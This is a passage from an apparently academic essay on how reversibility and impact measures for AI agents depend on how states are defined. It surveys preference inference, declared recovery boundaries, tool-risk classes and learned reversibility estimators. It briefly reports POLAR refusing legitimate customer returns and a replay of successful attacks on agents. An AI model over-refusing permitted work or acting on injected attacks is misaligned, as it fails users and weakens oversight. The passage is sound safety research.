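However, counting the rankings left open understates how much information the partition contains. Suppose 1,000 situations are divided into ten classes. Identifying the right partition takes about 3,300 yes-or-no answers, and ranking the ten classes takes about 22 more. By this measure, an overseer who supplies the partition has supplied more than 99 per cent of the information needed to sort the situations into ranked classes.

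In practice, specifying the partition takes much less information than this, because the count treats every way of sorting the situations as equally likely. A rule such as "ignore the positions of air molecules" sorts an enormous number of situations at once, and nearly everyone would accept it. Most of the information is needed for exceptions such as the bath water. The overseer may know about these, but they don't follow from any general rule.

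Requiring states to have exactly equal value before merging them is also demanding. An owner might like the vase a tiny bit less with each speck of dust. The coarsest reward-compatible representation would then have a separate state for each amount of dust, and an agent would face a penalty for removing dust it can't restore. To avoid this, the overseer has to decide how large a difference in value must be before it counts, which requires knowing something about how large the differences are as well as where they lie. A threshold alone doesn't determine which states to merge, because each amount of dust can be close enough in value to the next while the cleanest and dirtiest vases differ by much more than the threshold. Someone still has to decide where to divide them.

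### Reading preferences off the starting state

The strongest reply to Filan is that an agent may be able to learn what people value without asking anyone. People have usually lived in a place before a robot arrives, and the condition of the place reflects what they want. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) turn this idea into an algorithm in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*.

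Suppose Alice has crossed a room ten times, each time choosing between two equally short routes, one around a vase and one through it. If she didn't care about the vase, the chance of it surviving would be only $1/2^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. An intact vase is therefore strong evidence that she avoids breaking it.

The algorithm describes each state $s$ by a list of features $f(s)$ and assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum of them, $r(s) = \theta \cdot f(s)$. It also assumes that she usually chooses actions that lead to more reward, but sometimes makes mistakes. It then looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the observed state $s_0$ most probable:

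$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\tau} p(\tau \mid \theta).$$

The sum covers every history $\tau$ of a given length that ends in $s_0$. The robot combines the inferred reward with the reward for its own task. Shah and colleagues compared this method with undiscounted relative reachability in small gridworlds. For each method, they tuned the balance between the task and the additional reward or penalty. The table shows whether the robot behaved as intended when it knew where Alice had started.

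| Test | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid a vase on the direct route | Yes | Yes |
| Avoid stepping on a moving toy train | Yes | Yes |
| Harvest apples without an instruction | No | Yes |
| Put a battery in the train, task reward includes the train | Only with a small penalty | Yes |
| Put a battery in the train, task reward omits the train | No | Yes |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's route | Yes | No |

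The battery tests resemble the case of the bucket that the robot ought to kick. Nobody replaces the batteries, so using one is irreversible, and relative reachability penalizes it. The other method starts from a room where one battery is gone and the train is still running, and infers that Alice wants the train to run. It also wrongly infers that she dislikes batteries, because either preference would leave the room in nearly the same condition.

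The method failed on the distant vase because Alice had no reason to go near it, so the robot couldn't infer her preferences from the fact that it was intact. When the robot considered every possible starting point for Alice, some of her shortest routes passed through the vase, and the robot avoided the vase. But people also value some things that don't depend on their efforts. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere, which their algorithm wouldn't learn to protect.

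Krakovna described this method in 2019 as learning what is effectively an impact measure with no human input, and took it as evidence that a measure can use human values without all the work of learning them. Holtman objected to this way of counting human input. If an agent's measure of bad impact is whether its owner presses a button, the signal is a single bit, but it draws on everything the owner knows about harm. Similarly, a rule to keep the world close to its present condition draws on all the work people have done to arrange it.

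The experiments also required human input more directly. In the room with the vase, the designers supplied features for the number of broken vases, whether the robot was standing on a carpet, and the location of each door. The algorithm chose only the weights on these features. Without a feature for broken vases, it couldn't have given them a negative weight. It also has to treat the grandmother's vase and its replacement alike, because no feature separates them. Shah and colleagues call the hand-coded features and the known rules of the environment unrealistic assumptions, and note that relative reachability doesn't need the features. Their comparison is therefore evidence that an agent can learn which listed differences matter, but not that it can produce the list. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) simplifies the inference by treating the starting state as something people chose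 from the set of possible starting states, but this set also has to be specified.

In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, Lindner, Shah and colleagues (2021) tried to remove the hand-coded features. They explain that an agent can't learn both features and weights from one state, because the result would probably be degenerate, such as a reward of 1 for exactly the observed state and 0 for everything else. A robot with this reward would value only a return to the exact starting state, which is the return-based definition with the finest possible states. The researchers therefore train a separate neural network to compress the states it meets into a few numbers, and use those as features. The method reproduced some skills of simulated bodies, in some cases from a single state. But the network is trained to keep whatever helps to reconstruct states, not the differences people care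 about, so two vases that look the same would probably get the same numbers even if people value them differently.

In his discussion with Armstrong, Cohen suggested that an agent could look for features such that people seem to be pursuing simple functions of them, and then penalize irreversible changes to those features. If an owner keeps one vase in a padded case and leaves the others on an open shelf, her behaviour is easier to explain with a feature that distinguishes that vase from the rest. Cohen gave no algorithm for this, and what counts as simple depends on the language the agent uses to write its candidate features. The bath water would still be a difficult case, because a widow who leaves it in an ordinary bucket beside the pool behaves just like someone who doesn't care about it.

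## The view that the boundary of the state should be declared in advance

The widow could tell the robot about the bath water before it starts work. Developers of software agents have recently taken this approach. They accept that an action is reversible only relative to some description of the world, so they write that description down where others can inspect it. This description is called a recovery boundary, and it lists what an agent has to restore before an action counts as undone.

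A recovery boundary is a list that partitions situations into states. Two situations count as the same state if everything on the list is the same in both, whatever else differs. Designers in classical planning also list the facts that make up a state, but they describe a closed problem. A software agent works in systems that other people are also using, so whoever writes the list must decide how much of those systems, and of what those people know, to include.

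### Five classes and three conditions

*Can You Undo It?*, by Deepak Waghmare and Shaad Sufi, develops this idea in detail. Its five classes apply to each call an agent makes to a software tool.

| Class | Condition | Suggested policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No effect | Nothing changes within the declared boundary | Act |
| Restorable | The agent can put back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify |
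| Compensable | A known further action reaches an accepted equivalent at a limited, predictable cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| Hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Disclosure, permanent destruction or another effect that nothing can recall or make up for | Never act alone |

Exact restoration has three conditions. There must be a full record of the earlier state, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. The agent must already have the authority to write that state back without another person's help. No outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log may meet the first condition, but it doesn't ensure the other two.

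The formula for reachability already accounts for authority. It takes the best of the agent's own policies, so a return to the earlier state doesn't count if only a database administrator can carry it out. The condition about outsiders is a choice of states, because it makes what outsiders know part of the state to be restored. No agent can make people forget, so every disclosure becomes irreversible.

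Some changes notify people as a side effect, such as an edit that triggers an automatic alert. Waghmare and Sufi disregard the alert and classify the edit by whether the agent can reverse it. They classify deliberately sending content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the agent can delete the stored message. They acknowledge that the line between the two cases needs clearer guidance.

The worst effect of a call decides its class, and a call that the software doesn't recognize counts as irreversible. An operator can lower a call's class by arranging for a saved copy, but the software must receive confirmation that the copy exists before the call goes ahead. A saved copy can't lower the class of a disclosure.

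### Comparing the labels with tool hints and a reviewer

Waghmare and Sufi used AI to help draft labels for 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard through which AI agents call outside software. They labelled 333 tools as having no effect, 31 as restorable, 18 as compensable, 39 as hard to recover and 115 as irreversible.

The Model Context Protocol has its own, simpler way to describe a tool. A server can attach four yes-or-no hints, including whether the tool only reads data, whether it may destroy something and whether it deals with the outside world. The project warns that software must not trust these hints unless they come from a trusted server (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

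Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their own classes and could compare 481 tools. The hints and the draft labels agreed on 363 tools and differed on 118. The hints gave the more severe class for 85 of these and the milder class for 33. For 61 tools, the difference would change whether the agent has to ask a person. An agent that followed the hints would not ask about 20 tools where the draft label requires it, and would ask about 41 where the label doesn't.

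Some of these differences were unavoidable because the translation never produces the class "compensable". Waghmare and Sufi also stress that their labels are drafts, so a difference doesn't show which description is wrong.

Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools. He lacked the evidence to judge two of them, and 75 of his 148 ratings matched the draft label. He chose a more severe class 67 times and a milder one 6 times. The paper doesn't treat this level of agreement as a measure of accuracy. Sufi is one of its two authors and was the only reviewer. For 139 tools he approved ratings that an AI system had proposed, some of which contained mistakes. The original plan was for three people to rate the tools, but this didn't happen.

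The sample also understates the match across the registry, because it includes every restorable and compensable tool but only about a tenth of the tools with no effect. Weighting each class by its share of the registry raises the match from 51 to about 74 per cent.

Sufi's ratings matched 28 of the 34 draft labels of "no effect" and 30 of the 34 labels of "irreversible", but only 17 of the 80 labels in the three classes between them. He rated only one of the 31 tools labelled restorable as restorable. Waghmare and Sufi trace some of the differences to assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change, who could carry out the recovery, and whether to allow for possible failures. The written definition of exact restoration mentions both outsiders and authority, yet Sufi's ratings and the draft labels still differed over them. This is some evidence that people may apply the definition differently,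 but not proof, because it comes from a single review done with a lot of help from AI.

### What the Git and SQLite tests measured

Waghmare and Sufi also tested whether recovery works. This test gives firmer evidence because a program can compare the state before an action with the state after its reversal. They ran six tools in 16 scenarios, each with two sample texts. Three of the tools work with Git, which keeps successive versions of files, and three with SQLite, a database program.

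For Git, the measured state included the branch tip (the latest saved version on a line of work), the staging area (where a user collects changes for the next version), the working files, and the markers Git keeps during an unfinished merge. It left out reflogs (records of where each branch has pointed), timestamps, and objects that nothing refers to any more. For SQLite, the state included the tables and their rows but not the layout of the database file.

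These omissions affect which actions count as reversible. After an ordinary commit, which saves a new version, the soft reset command restored everything on the list. But Git adds one entry to the reflog for the commit and another for the reset. If the list had included reflogs, this way of undoing a commit would always have failed the test, just as nothing is reversible when the states include a clock.

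A longer list can also reveal a real problem. When the agent committed in the middle of a merge, the soft reset restored the branch tip, the staging area and the files, but not the merge markers. The draft label "restorable" was therefore too strong for that case, although another recovery method might work. The test would have missed this if the merge markers had not been on the list.

In SQLite, creating a table and then deleting it restored the original state, unless the table numbered its rows automatically. In that case, SQLite also created an internal table to keep count, which remained, empty, after the deletion. Waghmare and Sufi label table creation as compensable because the agent can return to an acceptable state, but not always an identical one. Probably nobody would have objected if they had left internal tables off the list of what counts as state, but then deleting even an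 automatically numbered table would have counted as an exact restoration.

### When going back erases a colleague's work

In another SQLite scenario, the agent created a table, a colleague added a row to it, and the agent then deleted the table. This returned the database to exactly the state it was in before the agent acted. With that starting state as the baseline, the return-based penalty is 0, even though the colleague's row is gone.

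Waghmare and Sufi tested the same problem with files. An agent edited a file, and a colleague then changed a different paragraph. They tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit:

- Restoring a saved copy of the whole file erased the colleague's change in all four trials.
- A cautious rule, which restores the copy only if nobody has changed the file since, left the file alone.
- A three-way merge, which uses the saved copy to separate the two sets of changes, removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's.

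When the colleague had changed the same line as the agent, the merge also left the file alone.

The successful merge produced the file that would have existed if the agent had done nothing, so the inaction baseline identifies the right target and the starting state identifies the wrong one. But the inaction baseline would not detect the loss in the database. If the agent had never created the table, the colleague couldn't have added a row to it, so the database without the table matches this baseline too. Of the three baselines that Krakovna and colleagues tested, only inaction at the last step would detect the loss, because it compares deleting the table with leaving it in place.

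Waghmare and Sufi conclude that a test of recovery should check separately whether the mistake is gone and whether legitimate later work has survived. In their test, a guard that checked for later changes blocked the deletion of the table, which preserved the row. Someone then has to decide what to do with a table that the agent shouldn't have created but that a colleague now uses.

### POLAR and the curator's relations

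POLAR, a system by Kang and colleagues, gives each action a score between 0 and 1 using a table of which tool undoes which. A human curator writes this table as an ontology with five types of relation. In the table below, $w$ is the curator's confidence in the ontology entry and $w_{\text{loss}}$ is the deduction for whatever the recovery fails to restore.

| Relation | Score |
| --- | --- |
| One tool exactly reverses another | $w$ |
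| A tool can reverse its own effect while some condition holds | $w$ if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| One tool partly makes up for another | $w(1-w_{\text{loss}})$ |
| A tool uses something up for good | 0 |
| A tool has an effect outside the system | 0 |

A sequence of steps gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and in the main experiments POLAR refused anything below 0.80. Suppose the curator's confidence is 0.9. If the deduction for a cancellation fee is 0.05, the score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.05) = 0.855, and the agent may proceed. If the deduction is 0.15, the score is 0.765, and POLAR refuses. Whether the agent may act can therefore depend on how much the curator thinks a fee matters.

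The curator also decides when two situations are the same. If an agent cancels a flight and books it again, the airline's system issues a new reservation number, so the curator treats the rebooking as partial compensation instead of an exact reversal. A passenger who only wants the seat may think nothing has changed, but an accountant who has to match invoices to reservation numbers may disagree.

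POLAR checks the conditions in its table against a projection of the current state, a list of facts such as the status of each reservation. It rebuilds this list at every turn from the database and the record of tool calls, so the language model's errors about the state can't enter it. But POLAR doesn't simulate the full state after the action or try out the recovery, so a high score means only that the curator has described a recovery, which may not work.

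Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six language models acting as customer-service agents for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. POLAR raised the average task reward in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company, including 4 of the 6 for the airline. In the shop, it often refused returns and exchanges because the curator had listed them as effects outside the system, although customers can have good reasons to ask for them.

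Task reward doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented, and it's hard to credit the ontology for the gains in reward. A version that accepted only exact reversals refused nearly every change, because no airline tool has an exact reversal. With one of the models, this version raised the reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the curator's distinctions helped more than refusing almost everything.

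### Outcomes that are acceptable without an exact return

Several schemes from 2026 use compensation, an idea from database research in which a program that can't cancel a completed step takes another step to make up for it. For example, an airline that can't erase a booking can issue a refund.

In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) apply this to users who change their instructions while an agent is working. An action is compensable if it has no exact inverse but a further action can leave the world in a state acceptable under the new instructions. What counts as restored therefore depends on the user's wishes. In their experiments, however, each tool's class is fixed before the task begins, and a language model judges whether an earlier action conflicts with the new instructions.

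Labeling a tool reversible or irreversible in advance can't be right for every change of mind. Suppose an agent has emailed guests an invitation to an indoor dinner, and the user then decides on an outdoor barbecue. A second email can correct the plan. The agent would have used the same tool if the user instead wanted to make the party a surprise for one of the guests, but a second email wouldn't help then, because that guest would already know about the party.

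The labels can still be useful. In simulated tasks, Zhai and colleagues had an agent go back only as far as the first conflicting action and compensate from there. Its results scored 3.07 out of 5, compared with 3.17 for an agent that undid everything and started again, and the difference was not statistically significant. The first agent discarded fewer than one completed step per run, compared with about eleven for the second.

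Their measure of how flexible a task is, the share of available tools that either change nothing or have exact inverses, has the weakness that it depends on how the designer divides the tools. If two of four tools qualify, the share is 0.5. If the designer splits one read-only tool into seven narrower ones, eight of ten tools qualify and the share rises to 0.8, although the agent can do nothing new. Relative reachability depends on the number of states in the same way.

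*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, a system that supervises agents operating applications through the screen and lets the user declare part of the boundary separately for each task. The user lists the values the agent should bring about and the facts it must preserve. In the paper's example, a user postpones a briefing by a day, so the calendar entry and the team announcement have to change but a flight booking must stay the same. If a colleague changes something during the task, the interface shows a conflict for the user to resolve. A verifier checks new screenshots against both lists, so the agent doesn't certify its own work. In the experiments, the verifier and the agent shared no conversation history but ran on the same AI model, so they could still make the same mistakes.

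TaskVM restored the earlier state in four of the six trials that tested this. The researchers acknowledge that it doesn't control the full state of the applications. Its checks also depend on what appears on the screen, so a meeting that an agent deleted and recreated may look unchanged even if the guests received a cancellation.

In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) counts an action as reversible only if the runtime, the software that runs the agent, can restore the earlier state by itself from its own snapshot. The paper has no class for actions whose effects can be compensated for. This definition leaves little room for interpretation, but it makes whether an action counts as reversible depend on how it is carried out. Writing to a file is reversible if the runtime holds the change in a buffer and irreversible if the change bypasses the buffer.

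The schemes give different verdicts on an agent that sends a message to the wrong person.

| Scheme | Who decides what counts as restored | A sent message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Can You Undo It?* | Whoever writes the tool's label, and the operator who approves exceptions | Irreversible |
| Kang and colleagues | The curator | Irreversible |
| Zhai and colleagues | The user, as interpreted by a language model | Compensable by a correction |
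| Yang and colleagues | The user, who lists the facts to preserve | Compensable by a cancellation |
| Metere | Whoever designs the runtime and its snapshots | Irreversible |

These verdicts are compatible because the schemes list different things. A correction can ensure that the recipient turns up on the right day, but it can't make him forget the first message. The overseer will probably accept the correction as a remedy if the message contained only a wrong date, but will care about what the recipient now knows if it contained a password or a medical record.

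### The limits of a declared boundary

The main advantage of a written boundary is that people can discover errors in it. Waghmare and Sufi want each declaration to list the affected state, the authority to restore it, the saved information, the recovery action and the conditions under which the recovery works. The test with the unfinished merge shows that a condition is missing, and a developer can add it. An agent that has learned to estimate reversibility from experience may not provide a statement that a developer can correct.

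A test is not much use unless it is independent of the declaration. The software passed all 738 checks of whether it assigns the class that its rules require, but Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected answers from the same rules. The checks therefore show that the software follows its rules but don't test whether those rules are right.

Even for a simple action, a declaration may need a lot of detail. When Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened a browser tab with unsaved text in a plain text box, the text came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a richer editor was lost in all three. No single label for "close tab" is right for all these cases, so the declaration has to specify the browser, the type of editor and the method of recovery.

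The approach works best in systems such as Git, where a program can list the parts of the state and compare them, but nobody has such a list for a kitchen. The five classes avoid this problem by treating any change to physical objects as at least hard to recover, so a robot would have to ask before moving a chair. This is safe, but it does not distinguish moving a chair from breaking a vase.

No backup can undo disclosure, so the overseer has to decide beforehand which actions might reveal something. This choice can matter a great deal. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of AI agents, including 29 in which they could link a successful attack to a particular action. A simple rule that separates reading from writing would have stopped the agent to ask a person before 18 of those actions. Their own guard would have done so before all 29, while asking nine more questions than the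 simple rule over 1,209 harmless runs. The guard catches the additional 11 only if the overseer treats a request for a web page as a possible way for data to leave, rather than as ordinary reading.

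## Whether an agent can learn the right states from experience

Nobody can list every state of a kitchen, so an overseer might prefer an agent that works out the states itself. Researchers have built agents that learn which of their actions they can undo, without anyone specifying the possible kinds of damage. These agents learn something useful, but what they count as returning to an earlier state still depends on what a designer chose to reward, record or let them observe.

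### Features learned from people's tasks

On AXRP, Krakovna suggested that a household assistant that moves around rooms and handles objects at people's request would develop internal representations of those objects, perhaps in the higher layers of its neural network. A designer could then use features from these representations, such as "the vase is green", to define the goals in an impact measure.

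Training rewards an agent for distinguishing situations that call for different actions. If people ask for the green vase, an agent that can't represent colour will sometimes bring the red one, and training will correct that mistake. Nobody asks for a particular arrangement of air molecules, so training doesn't reward the agent for representing one.

But the features depend on which tasks people assign. An owner can repeatedly ask for flowers in a vase without giving the agent any reason to distinguish her grandmother's vase from a copy. She would have to ask for her grandmother's vase and reward the agent only for bringing that one. People seldom assign tasks that involve things they only want left alone, such as the widow's bath water. The agent also needs features that people don't care about, such as the angles of its own joints. Features learned from tasks can therefore be too coarse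 in some respects and too fine in others, and someone would still have to choose among them.

Researchers have tested a narrower idea, that an agent can learn from experience what it is able to undo.

### Learning to reset

A reinforcement learning agent attempts a task many times, and a person often has to put everything back between attempts. In *Leave no Trace*, Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017) had the agent do this itself by learning both a forward policy for the task and a reset policy for getting back to a starting state.

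The agent also uses the reset policy as a safety check. For each state and action, the agent learns a value $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$, which estimates the total reward the reset policy would collect after that action. If the forward policy proposes an action whose value is below a threshold, $Q_{\min}$, the agent doesn't take the action and the reset policy takes over. If the reset policy fails a set number of times in a row, a person has to restore the environment, which the researchers call a hard reset.

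When a successful reset earns 1 and anything else earns 0, $Q_{\text{reset}}$ is the probability that the reset will succeed. It therefore estimates how reachable the starting states are under the policy the agent has learned so far, rather than under the best possible one. Early in training the agent knows few ways back, so it avoids many actions that it could in fact undo. As the reset policy improves, the agent can explore more.

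In a small gridworld with squares the agent could never leave, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut hard resets by 78 per cent without increasing the number of steps needed to solve the task. In a simulation where a robot arm pushes a puck, the method eventually earned the same reward as ordinary training with half as many hard resets. In a simulation of a robot running on a cliff, it used about a tenth as many and earned more reward.

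The researchers wrote the reward for resetting by hand for each task, and this reward determines which states are treated as the same. For the puck, it depends mainly on how far the puck is from its starting place, and the arm doesn't have to return to its own starting position. This is the same merger of states that would let the return-based measure pass the Box test. For the running robot, the reward depends on how close the robot is to its starting point and whether it is standing. The researchers scaled the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and counted anything above 0.7 as a successful reset. If the robot had broken a vase on its way, the reward would not have changed, and the reset would still have counted as a success.

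A designer could instead have the agent compare what it observes before and after. Eysenbach and colleagues note that a real robot would have to judge from noisy sensors whether it was back where it started. They add that if the first and last states are indistinguishable, the agent has succeeded in leaving no trace. This is reasonable if everyone who cares about the room makes the comparison, but a replacement vase might look the same on camera and still be obvious to the owner.

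The agent also can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has needed a hard reset from that state or a similar one, and which states are similar depends on its representation. The method treats all hard resets as equally bad, although a broken wine glass is worse than a block pushed out of reach. The researchers suggest giving each type of reset its own penalty, which would again require someone to list types of damage. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes a later agent that trains a classifier to predict whether its current state is irreversible, so that a person can intervene.

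### Learning an arrow of time

A reset policy needs a target. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, removed this requirement by looking for changes that tend to happen in one direction only. Their agent acts at random, and a neural network learns to assign each state a number $h(s)$ that tends to rise as time passes. In one version, training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t)\right] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h(s_{t+1}) - h(s_t)\right)^2\right].$$

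The first term rewards increases in $h$. The second penalizes every change, which keeps the numbers from growing without limit. The constant $\lambda$ controls the size of the penalty.

To see what this measures, suppose a vase is either whole or broken, and a fraction $f$ of the recorded changes between these states are breakages. The rest are repairs. Setting the derivative of the formula to zero gives

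$$h(\text{broken}) - h(\text{whole}) = \frac{2f-1}{2\lambda}.$$

The difference is $1/(2\lambda)$, the largest possible, if nobody ever repairs a vase, and 0 if repairs are as common as breakages. A designer can penalize any rise in $h$ by subtracting a multiple of it from the agent's reward.

The researchers tested the method in a seven-by-seven grid where a vase disappears if the agent walks into it. The learned $h$ stayed level while the agent moved around and jumped by about the same amount each time it broke a vase. The network had in effect learned to count broken vases, although nobody had labelled vases as important. Unlike the return-based measure, $h$ therefore distinguishes one broken vase from many. But the grid contained no replacement vases, so the test had no case where two owners would disagree about what counts as the same state.

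The results depend on whose behaviour the network learns from. Rahaman and colleagues give the example of kintsugi, the Japanese art of repairing broken pottery. In recordings of a kintsugi workshop, most changes would be repairs, so $f$ would be close to 0 and a broken vase would have a lower $h$ than a whole one. An agent that learned from those recordings would get no penalty for breaking a vase. Averaging over all possible policies would solve this in principle, but it requires too much computation. The researchers use random behaviour instead, because a random agent is unlikely to repair pottery. But a random agent is also unlikely to explore a complicated environment well.

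Two states can have the same value of $h$ even when the agent can't get from one to the other. If a room has a red vase and a blue one, breaking either might raise $h$ by the same amount. The room with only the red vase broken then has the same $h$ as the room with only the blue one broken, but no policy leads from one to the other.

Leaving details out of the state can also create an arrow of time. A pendulum slows down because friction passes its energy to molecules that the state doesn't record. The researchers tested the effect of friction with a simulated car in a valley. With friction, $h$ was highest when the car was at rest at the bottom, so rolling to the bottom looks irreversible. Without friction, $h$ was nearly constant. Yet in the standard version of this task, a skilled driver can get out of the valley by rocking back and forth, though a random driver rarely does.

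### Predicting which observation came first

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, apply the same idea by training a neural network to predict which of two observations came first. A program picks the observations from a record of the agent's behaviour, no more than a fixed number of steps apart, and shuffles them. Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a glass that falls from a table and shatters. The glass on the table always comes before the pieces on the floor. A rubber ball bounces back, so the ball on the table comes before the ball on the floor only about half the time.

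The network's probability for the opposite order is an estimate of reversibility. It is about 0.5 for the ball and close to 0 for the glass. When the estimate is below a threshold, an agent can subtract a penalty from its reward, or it can reject the action and choose again until it finds one above the threshold.

In a test called Turf, grass turns brown permanently when the agent walks on it. With the rejection rule and a threshold of 0.2, the agent learned to reach its goal by a stone path and spoiled no grass during training. The network had already learned from records of an agent that acted at random. An agent using this method would probably also avoid a carpet that shows permanent footprints, even if the owner didn't mind them, because the method responds to any visible change that goes only one way.

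What the agent can observe affects the estimate. Suppose a record contains many cases in which a vase breaks and somebody replaces it. If the camera can't distinguish the original from the replacement, the record shows a whole vase before a broken one as often as after it, so the estimate for breaking a vase is about 0.5. If each original has a visible maker's mark and the replacements have none, the marked vase always comes first, so the same learning method gives an estimate close to 0 for the same events. Adding a visible clock could make every step look irreversible, because the network could read off the order of any two observations.

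How reversible an event looks also depends on when the designer chooses to stop recording. In the test problem Cartpole, an agent moves a cart to balance an upright pole. The program ends an attempt when the pole leans too far, then restarts with the pole upright. Each recording stops before the restart, so a leaning pole looks hard to recover. If recording continued across restarts, it would show the pole upright after almost every fall, and falling would look much more reversible.

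The method works well on this problem for its intended purpose. A random agent that rejected actions below a threshold of 0.4 kept the pole up for the full 50,000 steps, while the better of two standard learning agents scored 2,801. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.4 increased the random agent's score from roughly 100 to the maximum, but Grinsztajn and colleagues warn that a threshold that is too high can prevent an agent from learning its task.

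### When nobody has tried to go back

Whether a state is reachable depends on what the best policy could do, but a record of experience shows only what the policy that produced it did. Grinsztajn and colleagues point out that if an agent always visits one place before another, the network will probably treat the order as fixed, even if a different agent could easily go back. They expect this to be less of a problem while the agent is still learning, because its policy keeps changing, and when its actions remain partly random.

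They also prove a result about random behaviour. If the policy takes every action with probability at least $\rho$ in every state, and some policy can undo an action within $K$ steps, the exact estimate for that action is at least

$$\frac{\rho^K}{2}.$$

An estimate below this limit would prove that the agent can't undo the action within $K$ steps, but the limit shrinks quickly as the way back gets longer. The paper includes a position from Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, where undoing one push takes at least 17 moves. With four equally likely actions, the limit is $0.25^{17}/2$, or about 0.00000000003. An estimate of 0.001 is far below any threshold the researchers used, but it doesn't prove the push is irreversible.

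The estimates were nevertheless accurate in the Sokoban tests, where Ferret says only about 1 per cent of actions are irreversible. An agent that used them as a penalty solved nearly all of 1,000 levels. Ferret estimates that about half of all levels require an irreversible action, so the penalty didn't stop the agent from taking such actions when it had to.

An agent in a household gets much less evidence than one that learns from millions of moves in a game. Suppose the household's records include 1,000 broken vases, of which the owner replaced only two. If the agent estimates the chance of reversing a break from these frequencies, it will get about 0.002, even if an agent with a credit card could order a replacement. An agent that uses this estimate to decide when to ask will ask too often.

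Records can also make an action look more reversible than it is for the agent. If the owner always replaces broken vases within the hour, the estimate will be close to 0.5, even though an agent without money or access to a shop can't replace them itself. The agent will break a vase without asking because in its records a whole vase always follows a broken one.

### Later methods and learned world models

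Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, criticize the method of predicting order because the network can overfit to the agent's habits. Their agent instead keeps a running estimate, for each state and action, of how often it has returned to exactly the same state within a fixed number of steps. This is simpler but also depends on habit, because the estimate falls towards zero if the agent never tries to go back, however easy that would be. The agent must also recognize the exact state when it returns, which is possible in their small test worlds but not in a kitchen.

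In one of these worlds, the method reduced falls from a cliff by more than 99.8 per cent. However, Sorstkins and colleagues found that most of the benefit came from a rollback, which returns the agent to its previous state after a bad step. A simulator can always do this, so the result is weak evidence about whether the agent learned which actions it could undo by itself.

*Learning State Representations via Retracing in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses reversibility to shape the state representation. It trains an encoder, which turns observations into states, together with a model of how those states change. An extra training term makes the state the model reaches by retracing its steps similar to the original state. This is reasonable when the agent has actually gone back, but if it has only replaced a vase, the term would train the encoder to ignore any difference between the old vase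 and the new one. The paper therefore says that identifying irreversible transitions is essential to the method. But identifying them requires a judgement about which states are the same, and the encoder is supposed to learn that judgement.

In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) tested several agents that learn without outside resets. In one task, the agent must get past a region that pulls it in. When the region was at its largest and its pull was too strong to escape, almost every test run of the method of Eysenbach and colleagues ended with the agent permanently trapped. When the researchers weakened the pull and changed nothing else, no run ended with the agent trapped.

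They also tested MoReFree, an agent that plans with a learned model of the world. The model didn't keep the agent from getting trapped while exploring, but it helped the agent eventually learn a policy that crossed the region fast enough to avoid capture.

To decide whether an agent is trapped, the benchmark's program saves the simulator's complete state and searches for a way back to a set of starting states. The designers specify this set and write a separate search for each kind of task. A search that misses a way back will label a recoverable state irreversible, although Shaik and Venkataraman call the labels conservative.

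One of their results gives some support to Krakovna's hope. They showed camera images to Qwen2-VL, an AI model that processes text and images, and asked it whether the situation was recoverable. Its answers scored 0.52 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a simple classifier trained on the model's internal features scored above 0.95, so the features contained the information even though nobody had trained the model for this purpose. However, the classifier learned which features to use from the benchmark's labels, and detectors of this kind did not transfer to very different tasks. A model's features may well distinguish the grandmother's vase from its replacement, but somebody would still have to label the difference as one that matters.

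### Changing only the representation

A direct test of how much the choice of states matters would keep the environment and the agent's behaviour fixed and change only which situations the agent can distinguish. None of these papers reports such a test for situations that people would disagree about counting as the same, like a vase and its replacement. Shaik and Venkataraman instead change the physics and keep the layout of each task the same. In the SafeLife experiments, Turner and colleagues changed how images became goals, but they measured attainable utility, not whether the agent could return to an earlier state.

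The closest test is by Rahaman and colleagues, who added irrelevant information to the state in the world with the vases and retrained their network. In one version they added random noise. The value of $h$ then fluctuated as the agent moved, but its jumps when vases broke were still clearly visible.

In the other version they added a clock. The network partly followed the clock, so $h$ rose by a roughly constant amount at every step, but most of the jumps for broken vases were still visible above this steady rise. The clock did less harm here than it does to the return-based definition.

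Even a constant rise can change what an agent does. Suppose the clock adds 0.1 to $h$ at each step and breaking a vase adds 1. If the designer penalizes every rise, a detour of five extra steps adds 0.5 to the penalty, so the agent still does better by walking around the vase. A detour of fifteen extra steps adds 1.5, so the agent does better by breaking it. A designer who knew about the clock could subtract the constant or remove the clock from the state, but the agent cannot learn from the record alone that people care about the vase and not the time.

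## What happens when the overseer and the agent divide the world differently

An overseer and an agent can each have a sensible list of states and still disagree about which actions are irreversible. If the agent's states are at least as fine as the overseer's, the agent can work out the overseer's verdict using a translation between the two lists, though somebody has to supply it. But if the agent's states merge situations that the overseer separates, no translation can recover the difference.

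### When a translation exists

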